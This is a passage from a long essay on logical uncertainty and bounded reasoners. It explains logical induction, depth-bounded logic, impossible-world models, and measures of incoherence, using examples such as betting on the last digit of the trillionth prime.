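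Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by requiring a trader's orders to vary continuously with the price. A trader that buys at 40 pence and sells at 60 must then have some price in between at which it does neither. For a series of sentences like X, one for each day, the price approaches 50 pence, eventually so closely that efficient traders cannot predict which side it will fall on.

The algorithm takes four steps each day:

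1. *List the traders.* It goes through all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit, considering one more pair each day. A program that doesn't produce a valid order in time makes no trade that day.
2. *Give them budgets.* It makes copies of each trader with budgets of £1, £2, £3 and so on. It scales down each copy's orders so that the copy cannot lose more than its budget in any surviving row.
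3. *Combine the orders.* It multiplies the orders of the k-th trader's copy with budget £b by 2<sup>−k−b</sup> and adds everything together. The resulting combined trader can never lose more than £2.
4. *Find the prices.* On day n, it searches for prices at which the combined trader would gain at most £2<sup>−n</sup>, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

Suppose there is only one sentence and its price is p. One trader orders 2 × (0.8 − p) shares and another orders 0.2 − p, where a negative order is a sale. The combined order is 1.8 − 3p, which is zero when p = 0.6. At that price, the first trader buys 0.4 of a share and the second sells 0.4. The price lies between the traders' estimates of 0.8 and 0.2, and is closer to 0.8 because the first trader orders twice as many shares for the same gap between estimate and price.

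When there are many sentences, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist. The proof uses a rule that raises the price of whatever the combined trader buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells. At prices that this rule leaves unchanged, the trader buys only at £1 and sells only at £0, and neither trade can make a profit. The algorithm closely approximates these prices by trying one list after another.

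The combined trader gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = £1 in total over all days. If some efficient trader could exploit the prices, one of its copies with a budget would also make unlimited profits. The combined trader gets a fixed fraction of those profits and can lose at most £2 on everything else, so its profits would be unlimited too. But its profits are below £1, so no efficient trader can exploit the prices.

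### What a logical inductor learns

The main theorems apply to every logical inductor, whatever algorithm it uses. They hold when the axioms are consistent and the deductive process eventually eliminates every row that conflicts with the axioms.

The price of each sentence eventually settles at a limit. If it kept moving between 40 and 60 pence, a trader could buy at 40, sell at 60 and make 20 pence each time. The limiting prices are coherent, so theorems have probability 1, refutable sentences have probability 0, and B is at least as probable as A if A implies B. Demski's 2012 method already approached coherent probabilities. Even pricing every sentence at zero until somebody proves it gives theorems probability 1 in the end.

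The agent can predict some theorems before they are proved. If a program can write down the n-th sentence of a series in polynomial time, and all the sentences are theorems, then the price of the n-th sentence on day n approaches £1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. *Logical Induction* compares this to G. H. Hardy's experience with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced formulas without rigorous proofs. After Hardy had verified enough of them, he could reasonably trust others that he was not yet able to prove.

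The agent also learns how sentences are related. Suppose a program provably outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input. For input n, the prices on day n of "the program outputs 0", "the program outputs 1" and "the program outputs 2" approach a total of £1 as n grows, even if running the program would take far longer than the agent has by day n. If another program can quickly list pairs of sentences, A<sub>n</sub> and B<sub>n</sub>, where A<sub>n</sub> provably implies B<sub>n</sub>, then the price of B<sub>n</sub> on day n will be at least that of A<sub>n</sub>, apart from an error that shrinks towards zero.

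This is a new answer to the question of which implications a bounded agent may use. Gaifman's agent respects an implication if its proof lies inside a chosen set of sentences. Manfred's agent respects an implication if it follows by truth table from theorems found in time. A logical inductor can come to respect an implication that nobody has proved, because similar implications have held before.

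Until it has learned such a pattern, its prices can be badly incoherent. *Logical Induction* describes a possible day 17 on which "A and B" is priced at 0.12 and B at only 0.01. Dividing the first by the second would make the probability of A given B 1,200%, so the definition of conditional probability has to cap the result at 1. Manfred's robot would never give "A and B" a higher probability than B when it can see the structure of the sentences.

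### Ten per cent for a digit of π

Savage's bettor needs probabilities for a digit too remote to calculate. The theorem about frequencies covers series of such questions whose answers look random to efficient traders. This means that no such trader can pick out an infinite part of the series in which the sentences are true more or less often than in the whole series, even by using the agent's own prices as a guide. If a proportion p of the sentences in such a series are true, the price of the n-th sentence on day n approaches p.

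The positions of the chosen digits of π must grow very quickly, because a trader can calculate the n-th digit in a number of steps polynomial in n and so would know the answer. Garrabrant and colleagues choose positions with the Ackermann function, which in its usual form gives the 3rd, 7th and 61st digits, followed by digit number 2<sup>2<sup>2<sup>65,536</sup></sup></sup> − 3. If efficient traders cannot predict these digits, the price of "this digit is 7" approaches 10 pence, as do the prices for the other nine values. Each price moves to £0 or £1 once the deductive process settles the question. The theorem assumes, but does not prove, that the digits look random to efficient traders.

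Good probabilities can still produce a bad record. Suppose sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and each block is tied to its own remote digit of π. All the sentences in a block are true if its digit is even and false if it is odd. Until anyone can calculate the digit, the right probability for every sentence in its block is 50%. But if the tenth block is true, the agent will have given 50% to a billion true sentences in a row. The proportion of true sentences never settles down, so the basic theorem doesn't apply. A stronger version handles this case by considering only ways of picking sentences that put limited weight on any block before its digit is known.

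### Is an unproved sentence still a string of symbols?

Manfred concludes that an agent may base the probability of an unproved sentence only on theorems about it that are already in its pool. A logical inductor starts from the same material, since only proved theorems enter its pool and the truth table treats equations as atoms. Until the relevant theorems are in the pool, a row in which 1 + 1 = 2 is false may not be ruled out.

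But the traders are programs that can read the symbols in a sentence. *Logical Induction* gives the example of sentences of the form "1 + 1 + … + 1 is even". The truth table doesn't determine whether the next sentence of this form is true until a theorem connects it to other sentences. A trader can count the ones, buy the sentence if the number is even and sell it if the number is odd. Once theorems in the pool have confirmed enough of its earlier bets, the trader has enough money to move the price of a sentence that no theorem in the pool mentions.

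Manfred's last step is therefore too strong. An unproved sentence may be only a string of symbols to an agent that can't deduce anything more about it, but the string's form is still evidence because of theorems about other sentences with a similar form. Logical induction shows that an agent can use this evidence without adding any theorems to the pool.

The difference matters most for general claims. After a million successful checks, Manfred's robot still gives the next instance a probability of at most 2/3. If every instance is provable, a logical inductor's price for the n-th instance on day n approaches £1, even if nobody can prove the general claim.

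Learning from form also leads to mistakes. A trader that had seen the theorems about smooth structures in every dimension except four would probably bet that the same held in four, and would lose. The criterion allows this because the trader loses only a limited amount on one exception, and its opponents do not make an unlimited profit. This seems better than Manfred's answer to the same example, which was to refuse to extrapolate at all.

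### How long the agent may have to wait

None of these theorems helps the player in the ten-second game. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if all its prices on day 23, or on any finite number of days, are changed to zero. An agent could price "the trillionth prime ends in 7" at 99 pence for the first billion days and still satisfy the criterion, as long as its prices after that were those of a logical inductor.

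There is also no general way to calculate how long a theorem's price will take to settle near £1. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the sentence's price would always be within that margin of £1 if the sentence were a theorem. We could then test whether any sentence was a theorem by searching for a proof while checking its price against smaller and smaller margins. If the sentence was a theorem, we would eventually find a proof. If it was not, its price would settle below £1, so we would eventually find the price outside some margin after the day calculated for that margin. This test would be an algorithm for deciding provability, which Church and Turing showed cannot exist.

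The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Suppose it considered only prices in whole pence and traders wanted to trade ten sentences. It would have 101<sup>10</sup>, or about 1.1 × 10<sup>20</sup>, lists of prices to search, and would have to check up to 1,024 combinations of true and false for each list. The real search uses finer prices, and the number of sentences can grow every day. Working out the budgets also requires finding which rows survive, so the algorithm depends on the same unlimited and/or/not reasoning as Manfred's robot.

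Garrabrant and colleagues fairly call their algorithm theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical. However, the criterion doesn't require a search as slow as the algorithm's, and they leave open how quickly other logical inductors could run or learn. Requiring protection only against traders with much less time would also make the agent faster, but less able to find patterns.

### Why it cannot be certain of every true generalisation

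A logical inductor never becomes certain of a sentence that has no proof, or certain that a sentence is false if nothing refutes it. Suppose the price of an unrefuted sentence fell towards zero. A trader could buy one share for 50 pence when the price dropped that low, another for 25 pence, and so on. It would never spend more than £1 in total, but its number of shares would grow without limit. Since nothing refutes the sentence, it is always true in some surviving row, where each share is worth £1. The trader would therefore exploit the prices, so the price cannot approach zero. A similar argument with sales shows that the price of a sentence without a proof cannot approach £1.

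For example, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, and the agent's final probability for that consistency stays below 1. But the agent learns to trust the axioms for proofs of any stated length. For any computable function f, the probability it gives on day n to "no proof of up to f(n) symbols leads to a contradiction" approaches 1 as n grows.

In 1964 Gaifman proposed a further condition, that the probability of "for every x, Q(x)" should equal the limit of the probabilities of "Q(0) and Q(1)", "Q(0) and Q(1) and Q(2)", and so on. An agent that was certain of every instance would then be certain of the general claim. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that this condition has drastic consequences for a coherent agent that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic.

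The agent already gives the correct probability, 0 or 1, to any sentence that a finite calculation can settle. If every instance of a general claim about such sentences is true, all the conjunctions of its instances have probability 1, and so does the claim. If one instance is false, every conjunction that includes it has probability 0, and so does the claim. The same reasoning applies to "there is" and can be repeated for each additional "for every" or "there is". The agent therefore gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define the set of arithmetical truths, so no computer could calculate these probabilities or even approach them in the limit.

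A weaker condition would apply only to Π<sub>1</sub> sentences, which have the form "for every x, Q(x)", where a calculation can check Q for each number. Π<sub>2</sub> sentences have the form "for every x, there is a y such that R(x, y)", where a calculation can check R for each pair of numbers. An example is "for every number n, there are two primes above n that differ by 2".

In 2013 Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that if a computable method of revising probabilities approaches certainty on every true Π<sub>1</sub> sentence, and its final probabilities are coherent in a weak sense, then its probability for some true Π<sub>2</sub> sentence approaches zero. One can see why from a sentence about the method itself. Let D be the sentence "for every n, there is a day after day n on which the probability of D is below 1/n". Gödel's technique for constructing self-referential sentences lets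 us write D in arithmetic.

1. Suppose D is false. Then for some n, the probability of D is at least 1/n on every day after day n.
2. This is a true Π<sub>1</sub> sentence, because a calculation can check the probability on any given day. The agent therefore approaches certainty about it.
3. But it contradicts D, so the probability of D must approach zero. It then cannot stay at or above 1/n, which contradicts step 1.
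4. So D is true, and its probability falls below 1/n for every n. If the probability settles down at all, it settles at zero.

The agent would end up certain that a true sentence was false. A logical inductor avoids this by remaining uncertain about some true Π<sub>1</sub> sentences. This seems like the right tradeoff for a bounded agent, which usually needs to know about particular instances and can still learn to predict them.

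Mercier and colleagues are more pessimistic about limits in general. If they drop Gaifman's condition and require certainty only about what is provable, they can construct coherent probabilities that a computer approaches in the limit, but not ones it can compute. They consider this of little use, because no one can tell at any stage how far the current value is from the final one. The same objection applies to a logical inductor's final prices. Mercier and colleagues suggest looking for a computable function that learns logically, perhaps by requiring only that an agent be certain of B once it has learned both A and "if A then B". That rule is close to the equation Garber used in 1983. Logical induction is arguably already a computable method of this kind, but its prices on any particular day need not satisfy even that rule.

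### From prices to decisions

A probability for an unproved sentence is useful when an agent has to act before a proof arrives. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of programs that can inspect one another before they decide whether to cooperate. One of them, FairBot, relies on finding a proof about what its opponent will do. With limited resources, it either finds the proof in time or doesn't, and it has no intermediate estimate to use. A logical inductor could assign a probability to "my opponent will cooperate" and revise it as new theorems were proved.

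This still does not answer Savage's question of whether a calculation is worth the effort. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, acknowledge that their algorithm makes no decisions, not even about what to think about. They also say it is unclear whether logical inductors make good use of old evidence, which was Garber's original concern.

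*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, centres on decisions. Its agent faces an endless series of choices, which can include bets on remote digits of π. Efficiently computable hypotheses replace traders, and each one pairs an option with a predicted reward. The agent must keep testing the hypotheses and follow those whose predictions of high rewards prove accurate.

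An agent of this kind learns to value a bet at its average payout if the results look random to it. If a ticket pays £1 when a remote digit is 7, the agent would learn to choose it over a guaranteed 5 pence, but not over a guaranteed 20 pence. But it learns this over many choices, and the theory does not ensure that its first bet will be sensible.

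## Logics with limited depth of inference

In the ten-second game, a clock limits the player's reasoning, but the clock is not part of the logic. Gaifman's local proofs use a finite set of sentences as the limit instead, though someone still has to choose the set. Other researchers have tried to base the limit on the kind of inference, so that some kinds take an agent effort and others don't.

Kurt Konolige's *A Deduction Model of Belief* (1986) gives a believer some starting sentences and a list of inference rules. As Halpern and Pucella explain in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, the rules must be sound, but they may be incomplete. For example, a believer might have modus ponens but no way to reason by cases. Suppose it believes "it is raining or snowing", "if it is raining, the match is off" and "if it is snowing, the match is off". It will never conclude that the match is off, however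 long it reasons, because the limit comes from the rules the modeller left out.

In 1984 Hector Levesque separated an agent's explicit beliefs, which it actually holds, from its implicit beliefs, which are everything that follows from them. Logical omniscience then describes only the implicit beliefs. Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015), in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*, argue that one kind of explicit belief is not enough, because the effort an agent should make depends on the situation. They imagine an instructor who truthfully tells a class that the exam will be easy. Standard logics of knowledge cannot explain how this helps the students, because an omniscient student would find every exam easy. Klassen and colleagues therefore define levels of belief, and measure effort by how deeply the agent nests reasoning by cases.

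### Reasoning with and without suppositions

One of Levesque's puzzles shows the difference that reasoning by cases makes. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Baldi and Hosni cite a finding that over 80% of people answer wrongly, mostly by saying that nobody can tell. The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her.

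The solver doesn't know whether Anne is married, so has to suppose first that she is and then that she isn't. In *An Informational View of Classical Logic*, D'Agostino (2015) calls such a supposition virtual information, and calls what the agent really holds actual information. The depth of an inference is the number of suppositions the agent must nest inside one another. An inference at depth 0 uses only actual information.

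D'Agostino gives a depth-0 argument from the premises "if p or q, then not-r", "p", and "if p and t, then r" to the conclusion "not-t".

1. From p, infer "p or q".
2. From "p or q" and the first premise, infer not-r.
3. From not-r and the third premise, infer that p and t are not both true.
4. Since p is true, infer not-t.

Each step applies a simple rule to sentences the agent already has. For example, the premises "p or q" and "not-p or q" together imply q. At depth 0 the agent can't use either premise, because the rule for "or" requires it to know that one part is false. At depth 1 it can suppose p, which makes not-p false, so the second premise gives q. It then supposes not-p, and the first premise gives q. Since q follows either way, the agent may keep q and drop both suppositions.

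At depth 2, the agent can make another supposition inside each case. Suppose the premises are "p or q or s", "p or not-q or s", "not-p or q or s" and "not-p or not-q or s", which together imply s. Supposing p makes the first two premises useless and reduces the others to "q or s" and "not-q or s". The agent must then suppose q and not-q in turn to reach s, and do the same under not-p.

At depth 0, nothing follows without premises, so an agent doesn't accept even "p or not-p" unless it knows whether p is true. At depth 1, it can suppose p, then separately suppose not-p, and "p or not-p" follows in both cases. Garber's agent, by contrast, had to be certain of every tautology from the start.

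### How much work each depth requires

If the premises and conclusion contain n symbols in total, an agent can check whether the conclusion follows at depth 0 in a number of steps proportional to n<sup>2</sup>. At depth k, the number is proportional to n<sup>k+2</sup>, provided that the agent supposes only sentences that already occur in the premises or the conclusion. For 1,000 symbols, ignoring constant factors, that is a million steps at depth 0, a billion at depth 1 and 10<sup>21</sup> at depth 5. Checking at any fixed depth therefore takes polynomial time, but only the lowest depths are practical for long arguments.

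Every valid argument about "and", "or" and "not" can be derived at some depth, and a depth equal to the number of atoms in the argument is always enough. But no single depth is enough for all such arguments unless P = NP, because deciding whether one and/or/not sentence implies another is coNP-complete.

D'Agostino defines depth without mentioning time or computation, and the checks are fast as a consequence of that definition. This makes depth a more principled measure than seconds or a count of steps, but the value of k still has to be chosen, and only 0 is obviously special. Klassen and colleagues say that an agent needs a separate mechanism to decide how much effort to make, so Savage's question of whether a calculation is worthwhile is still open.

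The other choice is which sentences the agent may suppose. If it may suppose only atoms, it can prove "p or not-p" at depth 1, but it may need a greater depth if a long sentence replaces p. It would then accept one argument and miss another of the same form. Eells made the same complaint about Garber's agent. The problem is avoided if the agent may suppose any part of the premises or the conclusion.

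A chain of depth-0 inferences stays at depth 0, however long it is. At greater depths, the depths can add up. If B follows from A at depth 1, and C follows from A and B together at depth 1, then C may follow from A only at depth 2. Gaifman found a similar problem with limits on the number of steps.

A depth limit also keeps some contradictions from implying everything. "p or q", "p or not-q", "not-p or q" and "not-p or not-q" cannot all be true, but an agent at depth 0 can hold all four without inferring that 2 + 2 = 5. At depth 1, the agent can use one supposition, and since both p and not-p lead to a contradiction, every sentence follows. D'Agostino and Solares-Rojas develop similar limits for other logics in *Tractable depth-bounded approximations to FDE and its satellites*, including one logic in which a contradiction never implies everything.

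The main weakness of depth as an account of the ten-second game is that a long calculation can have depth 0. Manfred's calculator keeps adding 1, which requires no suppositions. An agent that held a conditional for each addition would reach the sum by modus ponens alone, and could get the last digit of the trillionth prime the same way from a long enough list of premises. Counting up to that prime would take more than 10<sup>13</sup> symbols. D'Agostino acknowledges that even easy inferences use up resources, but sets the issue aside. Depth therefore explains why people miss the answer about Anne, but an account of the person betting on the prime also needs a limit on time or on the number of premises.

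Experiments are needed to show whether depth predicts which arguments people find hard. LUCI Lab (2026), a logic group at the University of Milan, held a workshop in February as part of a project that combines theory and experiments on the resources reasoning requires. *Depth-bounded epistemic logic* (2023) uses "depth" in a different sense, for how many times "knows that" can occur inside another "knows that". That limit matters in puzzles where people must reason about what others know about one another.

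### Belief functions that approach probabilities

Baldi and Hosni use depth to build an alternative to ordinary probabilities. They object to the rule that P(not-A) = 1 − P(A), because it turns a lack of information about A into information about not-A. Their agent starts with probabilities for only the few sentences it has real information about. It then splits each sentence into two cases, supposing something true in one and false in the other, and divides the sentence's probability between them. At depth k, it has made up to k such splits along each branch.

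The agent's *belief* in A is the total probability of the cases from which A follows at depth 0. The *plausibility* of A is the total probability of the cases from which not-A does not follow at depth 0.

Their main example is Daniel Ellsberg's urn, in which a third of the balls are red and the rest are yellow or green in unknown proportions. The agent begins with a probability of 1/3 for "red" and 2/3 for "yellow or green". It also knows that each ball has exactly one of the three colours, through sentences such as "if it is red, it is neither green nor yellow". At depth 1, it splits "yellow or green" into the cases "yellow" and "not yellow", and in this example it gives each case half of the 2/3.

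| Colour of the ball | Belief, depth 0 | Plausibility, depth 0 | Belief, depth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Yellow | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Green | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Yellow or green | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

At depth 0, the beliefs in yellow and green add up to 0, although the belief in "yellow or green" is 2/3. The plausibility of red is 1 because the agent hasn't yet considered yellow and green in turn, which it must do to work out that a ball of either colour cannot be red. At depth 1, belief and plausibility are equal for every colour, and the beliefs add up as probabilities should.

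The same method works for the ten-second bettor, who starts with all the probability on "it ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9", so the belief in 3 is 0 and the plausibility of 3 is 1. The bettor can consider the case where the digit is 1 or 3 and the case where it is not, then split each case once more. If the bettor divides the probability equally at every split, the belief in each digit is 1/4 at depth 2. The bettor chooses equal divisions by judgement, since the logic allows any others.

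This approach weakens the requirement that P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever A implies B. Let A be "(p or q) and (not-p or q)" and B be "q", and suppose the agent gives A a probability of 1. At depth 0, its belief in B is 0. If it then considers the cases p and not-p separately, q follows in both and its belief in B rises to 1. If it had split on an unrelated sentence instead, its belief in B would still be 0.

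Baldi and Hosni prove more generally that if A implies B at depth k, the agent's belief in A at depth k + 1 cannot exceed its belief in B. The result assumes that the agent has chosen the suppositions that do most to settle "if A then B" and that there are no hidden contradictions. The first assumption is unnecessary when A implies B at depth 0. An agent that holds "if it rains, there are clouds" in every case can therefore never believe more strongly in rain than in clouds.

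Two theorems connect these beliefs to ordinary probabilities:

- For any probability function on and/or/not sentences, some sequence of divisions produces beliefs that approach it. With n atoms, the beliefs match it exactly by depth n.
- In the other direction, the beliefs approach a probability function if the divisions eventually settle every sentence in every case, and if no case contains a contradiction that the agent cannot see at depth 0.

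That last condition excludes some of the situations that matter most for logical uncertainty. Suppose an agent gives 30% of its probability to a case containing the four conflicting sentences about p and q. With one supposition, the agent would discover that the case is impossible and have to move the 30% elsewhere. Baldi and Hosni leave out such situations because including them would complicate their definitions without much gain for their main results. But a bounded agent often gives some probability to impossible cases, and in general it can't check the condition without solving satisfiability problems.

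They also show when an agent can do the calculations in polynomial time. The agent receives linear constraints on its beliefs, such as "the belief in A is at least twice the belief in B", and must find beliefs and plausibilities that satisfy a weakened version of them. Besides fixing k, Baldi and Hosni require that:

- the agent starts from the sentences in the constraints;
- it supposes only parts of those sentences;
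- it makes the same suppositions for every starting sentence;
- its suppositions settle as many of the parts as possible at that depth.

Under the same restrictions, the agent can also find the range of values that the constraints allow for any further sentence. The method tries every permitted choice of suppositions, and with s parts there are up to s<sup>2<sup>k</sup>−1</sup> choices at depth k. For 50 parts, the maximum is 50 choices at depth 1, 125,000 at depth 2 and about 780 billion at depth 3. Baldi and Hosni describe their algorithms as essentially brute force and hope for better ones.

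An agent that changes its logic may still be able to appeal to the Dutch book argument for probability. Hosni and Landes (2023), in *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability*, credit Jeff Paris with showing that de Finetti's justification doesn't depend on classical logic, and that many logics have their own version of coherence. But if an agent has to name one of four digits, and each has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, these numbers give it no reason to prefer any of them.

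### Impossible worlds and awareness

In the standard logic of knowledge, an agent knows whatever is true in every world it considers possible. The agent is logically omniscient because every tautology is true in all of these worlds. Halpern and Pucella compare several ways to avoid this and find that the choice matters a great deal when probabilities are involved.

One way to limit inference is to say that an agent knows A only if it is aware of A and A is true in all the worlds it considers possible. This limits what the agent knows, but the worlds still follow the rules of logic, and the probability of a sentence is still the total probability of the worlds where it is true. So all the probability axioms hold, including the rule that equivalent sentences have equal probabilities.

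Another way is to let the agent consider impossible worlds, which need not obey logic. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.5 to a world where only A is true and 0.5 to a world where both A and not-A are true. Then P(A) = 1 and P(not-A) = 0.5, although the probabilities of the worlds add up to 1. Halpern and Pucella prove that if the agent may consider any impossible worlds, the only general constraint on the probability of a sentence is that it lies between 0 and 1.

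Halpern and Pucella give the example of Alice, who doesn't know whether a number n is prime. If n is prime, it is prime in every possible world. An awareness model can represent her ignorance by making her unaware of the sentence "n is prime", but the sentence still has probability 1. With impossible worlds, she can consider one world where n is prime and another where it isn't, and give each a probability. This describes someone who is considering the question but hasn't found the answer much better. They think awareness models suit people who have never thought of a possibility, or cases where the modeller cares only whether an agent has worked something out, not how. When the modeller knows which algorithm the agent uses, it is often simplest to say that the agent knows whatever the algorithm confirms.

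Impossible worlds are difficult to choose. If Alice looked closely at a world where 15 was prime, she would find 3 and 5 in it and could multiply them to get 15. Halpern and Pucella suggest describing the worlds without such detail. For k numbers whose primality matters to her, Alice starts with 2<sup>k</sup> worlds, one for each combination of prime and not prime. A simple test then removes the worlds that are clearly impossible. It might confirm that 3 is prime but not that 2<sup>24,036,583</sup> − 1 is. The test becomes stricter as Alice does more calculation.

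Each of these worlds obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not", so Alice's probabilities are coherent with respect to those rules even though all but one of the worlds are impossible. The worlds work like the rows of the truth table that Manfred's robot uses, and theorems rule them out in the same way. A depth limit could provide the simple test if Alice discarded every world whose description let her derive a contradiction at depth k. This would be less arbitrary than listing impossible worlds by hand, but Alice would again need a limit on the length of her calculations.

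### Does the agent still understand the sentence?

Manfred treats a sentence as a string of symbols when an agent can't work out its consequences. Depth-bounded logic instead separates understanding a sentence from being able to draw every consequence of it. D'Agostino, in *Informational semantics, non-deterministic matrices and feasible deduction*, gives "and", "or" and "not" the same rules at every depth. An agent that moves from depth 0 to depth 1 gains only the ability to make a supposition, and the rule for suppositions isn't specific to any of these words. On this account, someone who gets the puzzle about Anne wrong means the same by "not" as someone who gets it right.

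This separation depends on how one writes the rules. In textbook natural deduction, the rule for "if" is conditional proof, which van Fraassen wanted to add to Garber's system. Conditional proof requires a supposition, so limiting suppositions would weaken the rule and arguably change what "if" means. In D'Agostino's system, the basic rules let the agent infer "if A then B" only from not-A or from B.

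D'Agostino explains the meaning of each logical word by the information an agent holds. The agent may have the information that a sentence is true, that it is false, or neither. The philosopher W. V. Quine had noticed that ordinary truth tables don't work in this setting. Someone who can't identify an animal will still deny "it is a mouse and it is a chipmunk", but may leave "it is a mouse and it is in the kitchen" open, even if they have no information about whether either part is true in both cases. The table for "and" therefore allows the result to be either false or undetermined when the agent lacks information about both parts, and other information may settle which one applies.

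One objection is that anyone who understands "or" and "not" would accept "it ends in 3 or it does not", but an agent at depth 0 doesn't. D'Agostino answers that the agent has no information from which to extract this sentence and would have to suppose something to reach it. This answer is consistent, but it relies on explaining meaning through information. Someone who explains meaning through truth could instead say that the agent knows what would make the sentence true but hasn't yet noticed that every case makes it true. On either view, an agent can understand a sentence and still fail to see that it follows.

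Understanding seems to require some inferences, though. Unrestricted impossible worlds allow an agent to accept "p and q" but never p, and such an agent would give no sign of understanding "and". The rules at depth 0 are a reasonable minimum for understanding words like "and", because they are easy to apply and each one concerns a single word.

The logic treats sentences with "prime" or "ends in 3" as atoms, so it doesn't cover what it is to understand these words. In *Extending Depth-Bounded Reasoning to First-Order Logic*, D'Agostino, Larese and Modgil (2025) add rules for "for every" and "there is", along with a similar series of approximations. One could likewise treat the two axioms for addition as rules that fix the meaning of "+". A person who can apply them to small numbers would then understand "298 + 587 = 885" before working it out. The ten-second bettor is in much the same position,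 since they know how to count primes and which result would win the bet.

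## Is the bounded agent incoherent? The debate since 2012

The ten-second bettor can understand "the trillionth prime ends in 3" and still give it a probability of 1/4, although coherence requires 1. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane concluded in 2012 that such a person is incoherent, and that we should ask how incoherent they are. Pettigrew thinks the usual standard of coherence is too strong. Others accept that standard, but only for ideal reasoners.

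### How large is the sure loss?

Suppose that exactly one of A, B and C must be true, and an agent prices a £1 ticket on each at 50 pence. A bookmaker sells the agent all three for £1.50. Only one ticket pays, so the agent loses 50 pence. Doubling the stakes would double the loss without making the agent less coherent, so Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane divide the guaranteed loss by a measure of the size of the bets. The agent's rate of incoherence is the highest ratio that a bookmaker can force. One measure adds up the most the agent could lose on each ticket, which comes to £1.50 and gives a rate of 1/3. Another is the tickets' total face value of £3, which gives a rate of 1/6. A coherent agent has a rate of zero on either measure.

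The face-value rate is the smallest adjustment that would make the prices coherent, measured by the price that moves furthest. Here the agent could move each price from 1/2 to 1/3, and no smaller adjustment would do. The agent that priced rain at 0.5 and clouds at 0.3 could move both to 0.4, so its rate is 0.1. This equals its sure loss of 20 pence divided by the £2 face value of the tickets. If it had priced rain at 0.3 and clouds at 0.5, it would have lost nothing by ignoring the implication.

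Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane show how an incoherent agent can price a new question without raising its rate of incoherence. With the face-value rate, the agent can find the nearest coherent prices and work out the new price from those. For "A or B", this gives 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, and any price from 1/2 to 5/6 keeps the rate at 1/6. But if the agent applies the addition rule to its own incoherent prices, it can raise the rate. Its prices for A and B add up to £1, so the bookmaker can sell it tickets on "A or B" and on C for £1.50 in total. Exactly one of them pays, so the agent loses 50 pence on tickets with a total face value of £2, and its rate rises to 1/4.

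### Scoring a single mathematical fact

The rates work less well for a question like Savage's. Only one set of prices for the last digit of the trillionth prime is consistent with arithmetic: £1 for 3 and nothing for the other digits. The face-value rate is therefore the largest error in any single price. The careful bettor, who prices 3 at 25 pence, has a rate of 0.75. An agent that priced all ten digits at 50 pence would have a lower rate, 0.5, although it would pay £5 for a set of tickets worth £1.

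Dividing the loss by the most the agent could lose doesn't help. Anyone who sells a ticket on 3 for less than £1 is certain to lose the maximum possible on it, so prices of 1 penny and 99 pence both give a rate of 1. Adding up the squared errors works better, giving the careful bettor a score of 0.75 and the other agent 2.5, where lower is better.

The careful bettor can work out both scores of 0.75 without knowing the digit, because they would be the same whether it were 1, 7 or 9. But only someone who knew the digit could say which prices to raise and which to lower. If the agent knows how its sentences are related, as with A, B and C, the rule for new prices is useful to it. Otherwise, it can tell from a high rate that its prices are wrong, but not how to correct them.

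### The statistician's stooge

An agent can sometimes stay coherent by arranging not to know which number it is estimating. I. J. Good imagined an assistant, the "statistician's stooge", who runs an experiment and passes on only part of the information. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane discuss this device in connection with estimating 2/π by sampling.

If you drop a needle on a floor whose boards are exactly as wide as the needle is long, the chance that it lands across a crack is 2/π, or about 0.637. A statistician who is certain of all mathematics cannot learn anything about that number. But suppose the stooge drops the needle 1,000 times and reports only that 640 of 1,000 independent trials succeeded, each with the same unknown chance, without saying what the trials were. A statistician who began by treating every value of that chance as equally likely would now estimate it at 0.640, give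 or take 0.015, and would be coherent throughout.

This is a slow way to calculate, because each further decimal place takes a hundred times as many throws. But it gives probabilities for a mathematical constant from observation, without a proof of the constant's value. A stooge could also help the ten-second bettor by drawing a 14-digit prime at random and keeping it secret. The bettor could then coherently give "it ends in 3" a probability of about 1/4.

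A problem arises when the stooge reveals the number. A coherent statistician who learns that the unknown chance is 2/π must replace the estimate with the exact value, whereas the ten-second bettor knew from the start which prime the question was about.

### Cases the agent has not ruled out

Pettigrew changes the standard so that a loss counts as sure only if it occurs in every case the agent has not ruled out. An agent meets this standard, which he calls Personal Probabilism, if its probabilities are a weighted average of the truth-values in those cases.

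He makes the same change to an argument for coherence that does not involve betting. In 1998 James Joyce proposed judging probabilities by how close they are to the truth. A common measure of this is the sum of squared errors. The table compares probabilities of 0.5 for rain and 0.3 for clouds with 0.4 for each.

| Case | Squared error of 0.5 and 0.3 | Squared error of 0.4 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
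| Rain and clouds | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Clouds but no rain | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Neither | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Rain but no clouds | 0.34 | 0.52 |

The coherent pair is more accurate in the first three cases, so if those are the only cases considered, the agent would have been more accurate with that pair whatever the weather. But if the agent has not ruled out rain without clouds, it has no guarantee that switching to the coherent pair would improve its accuracy.

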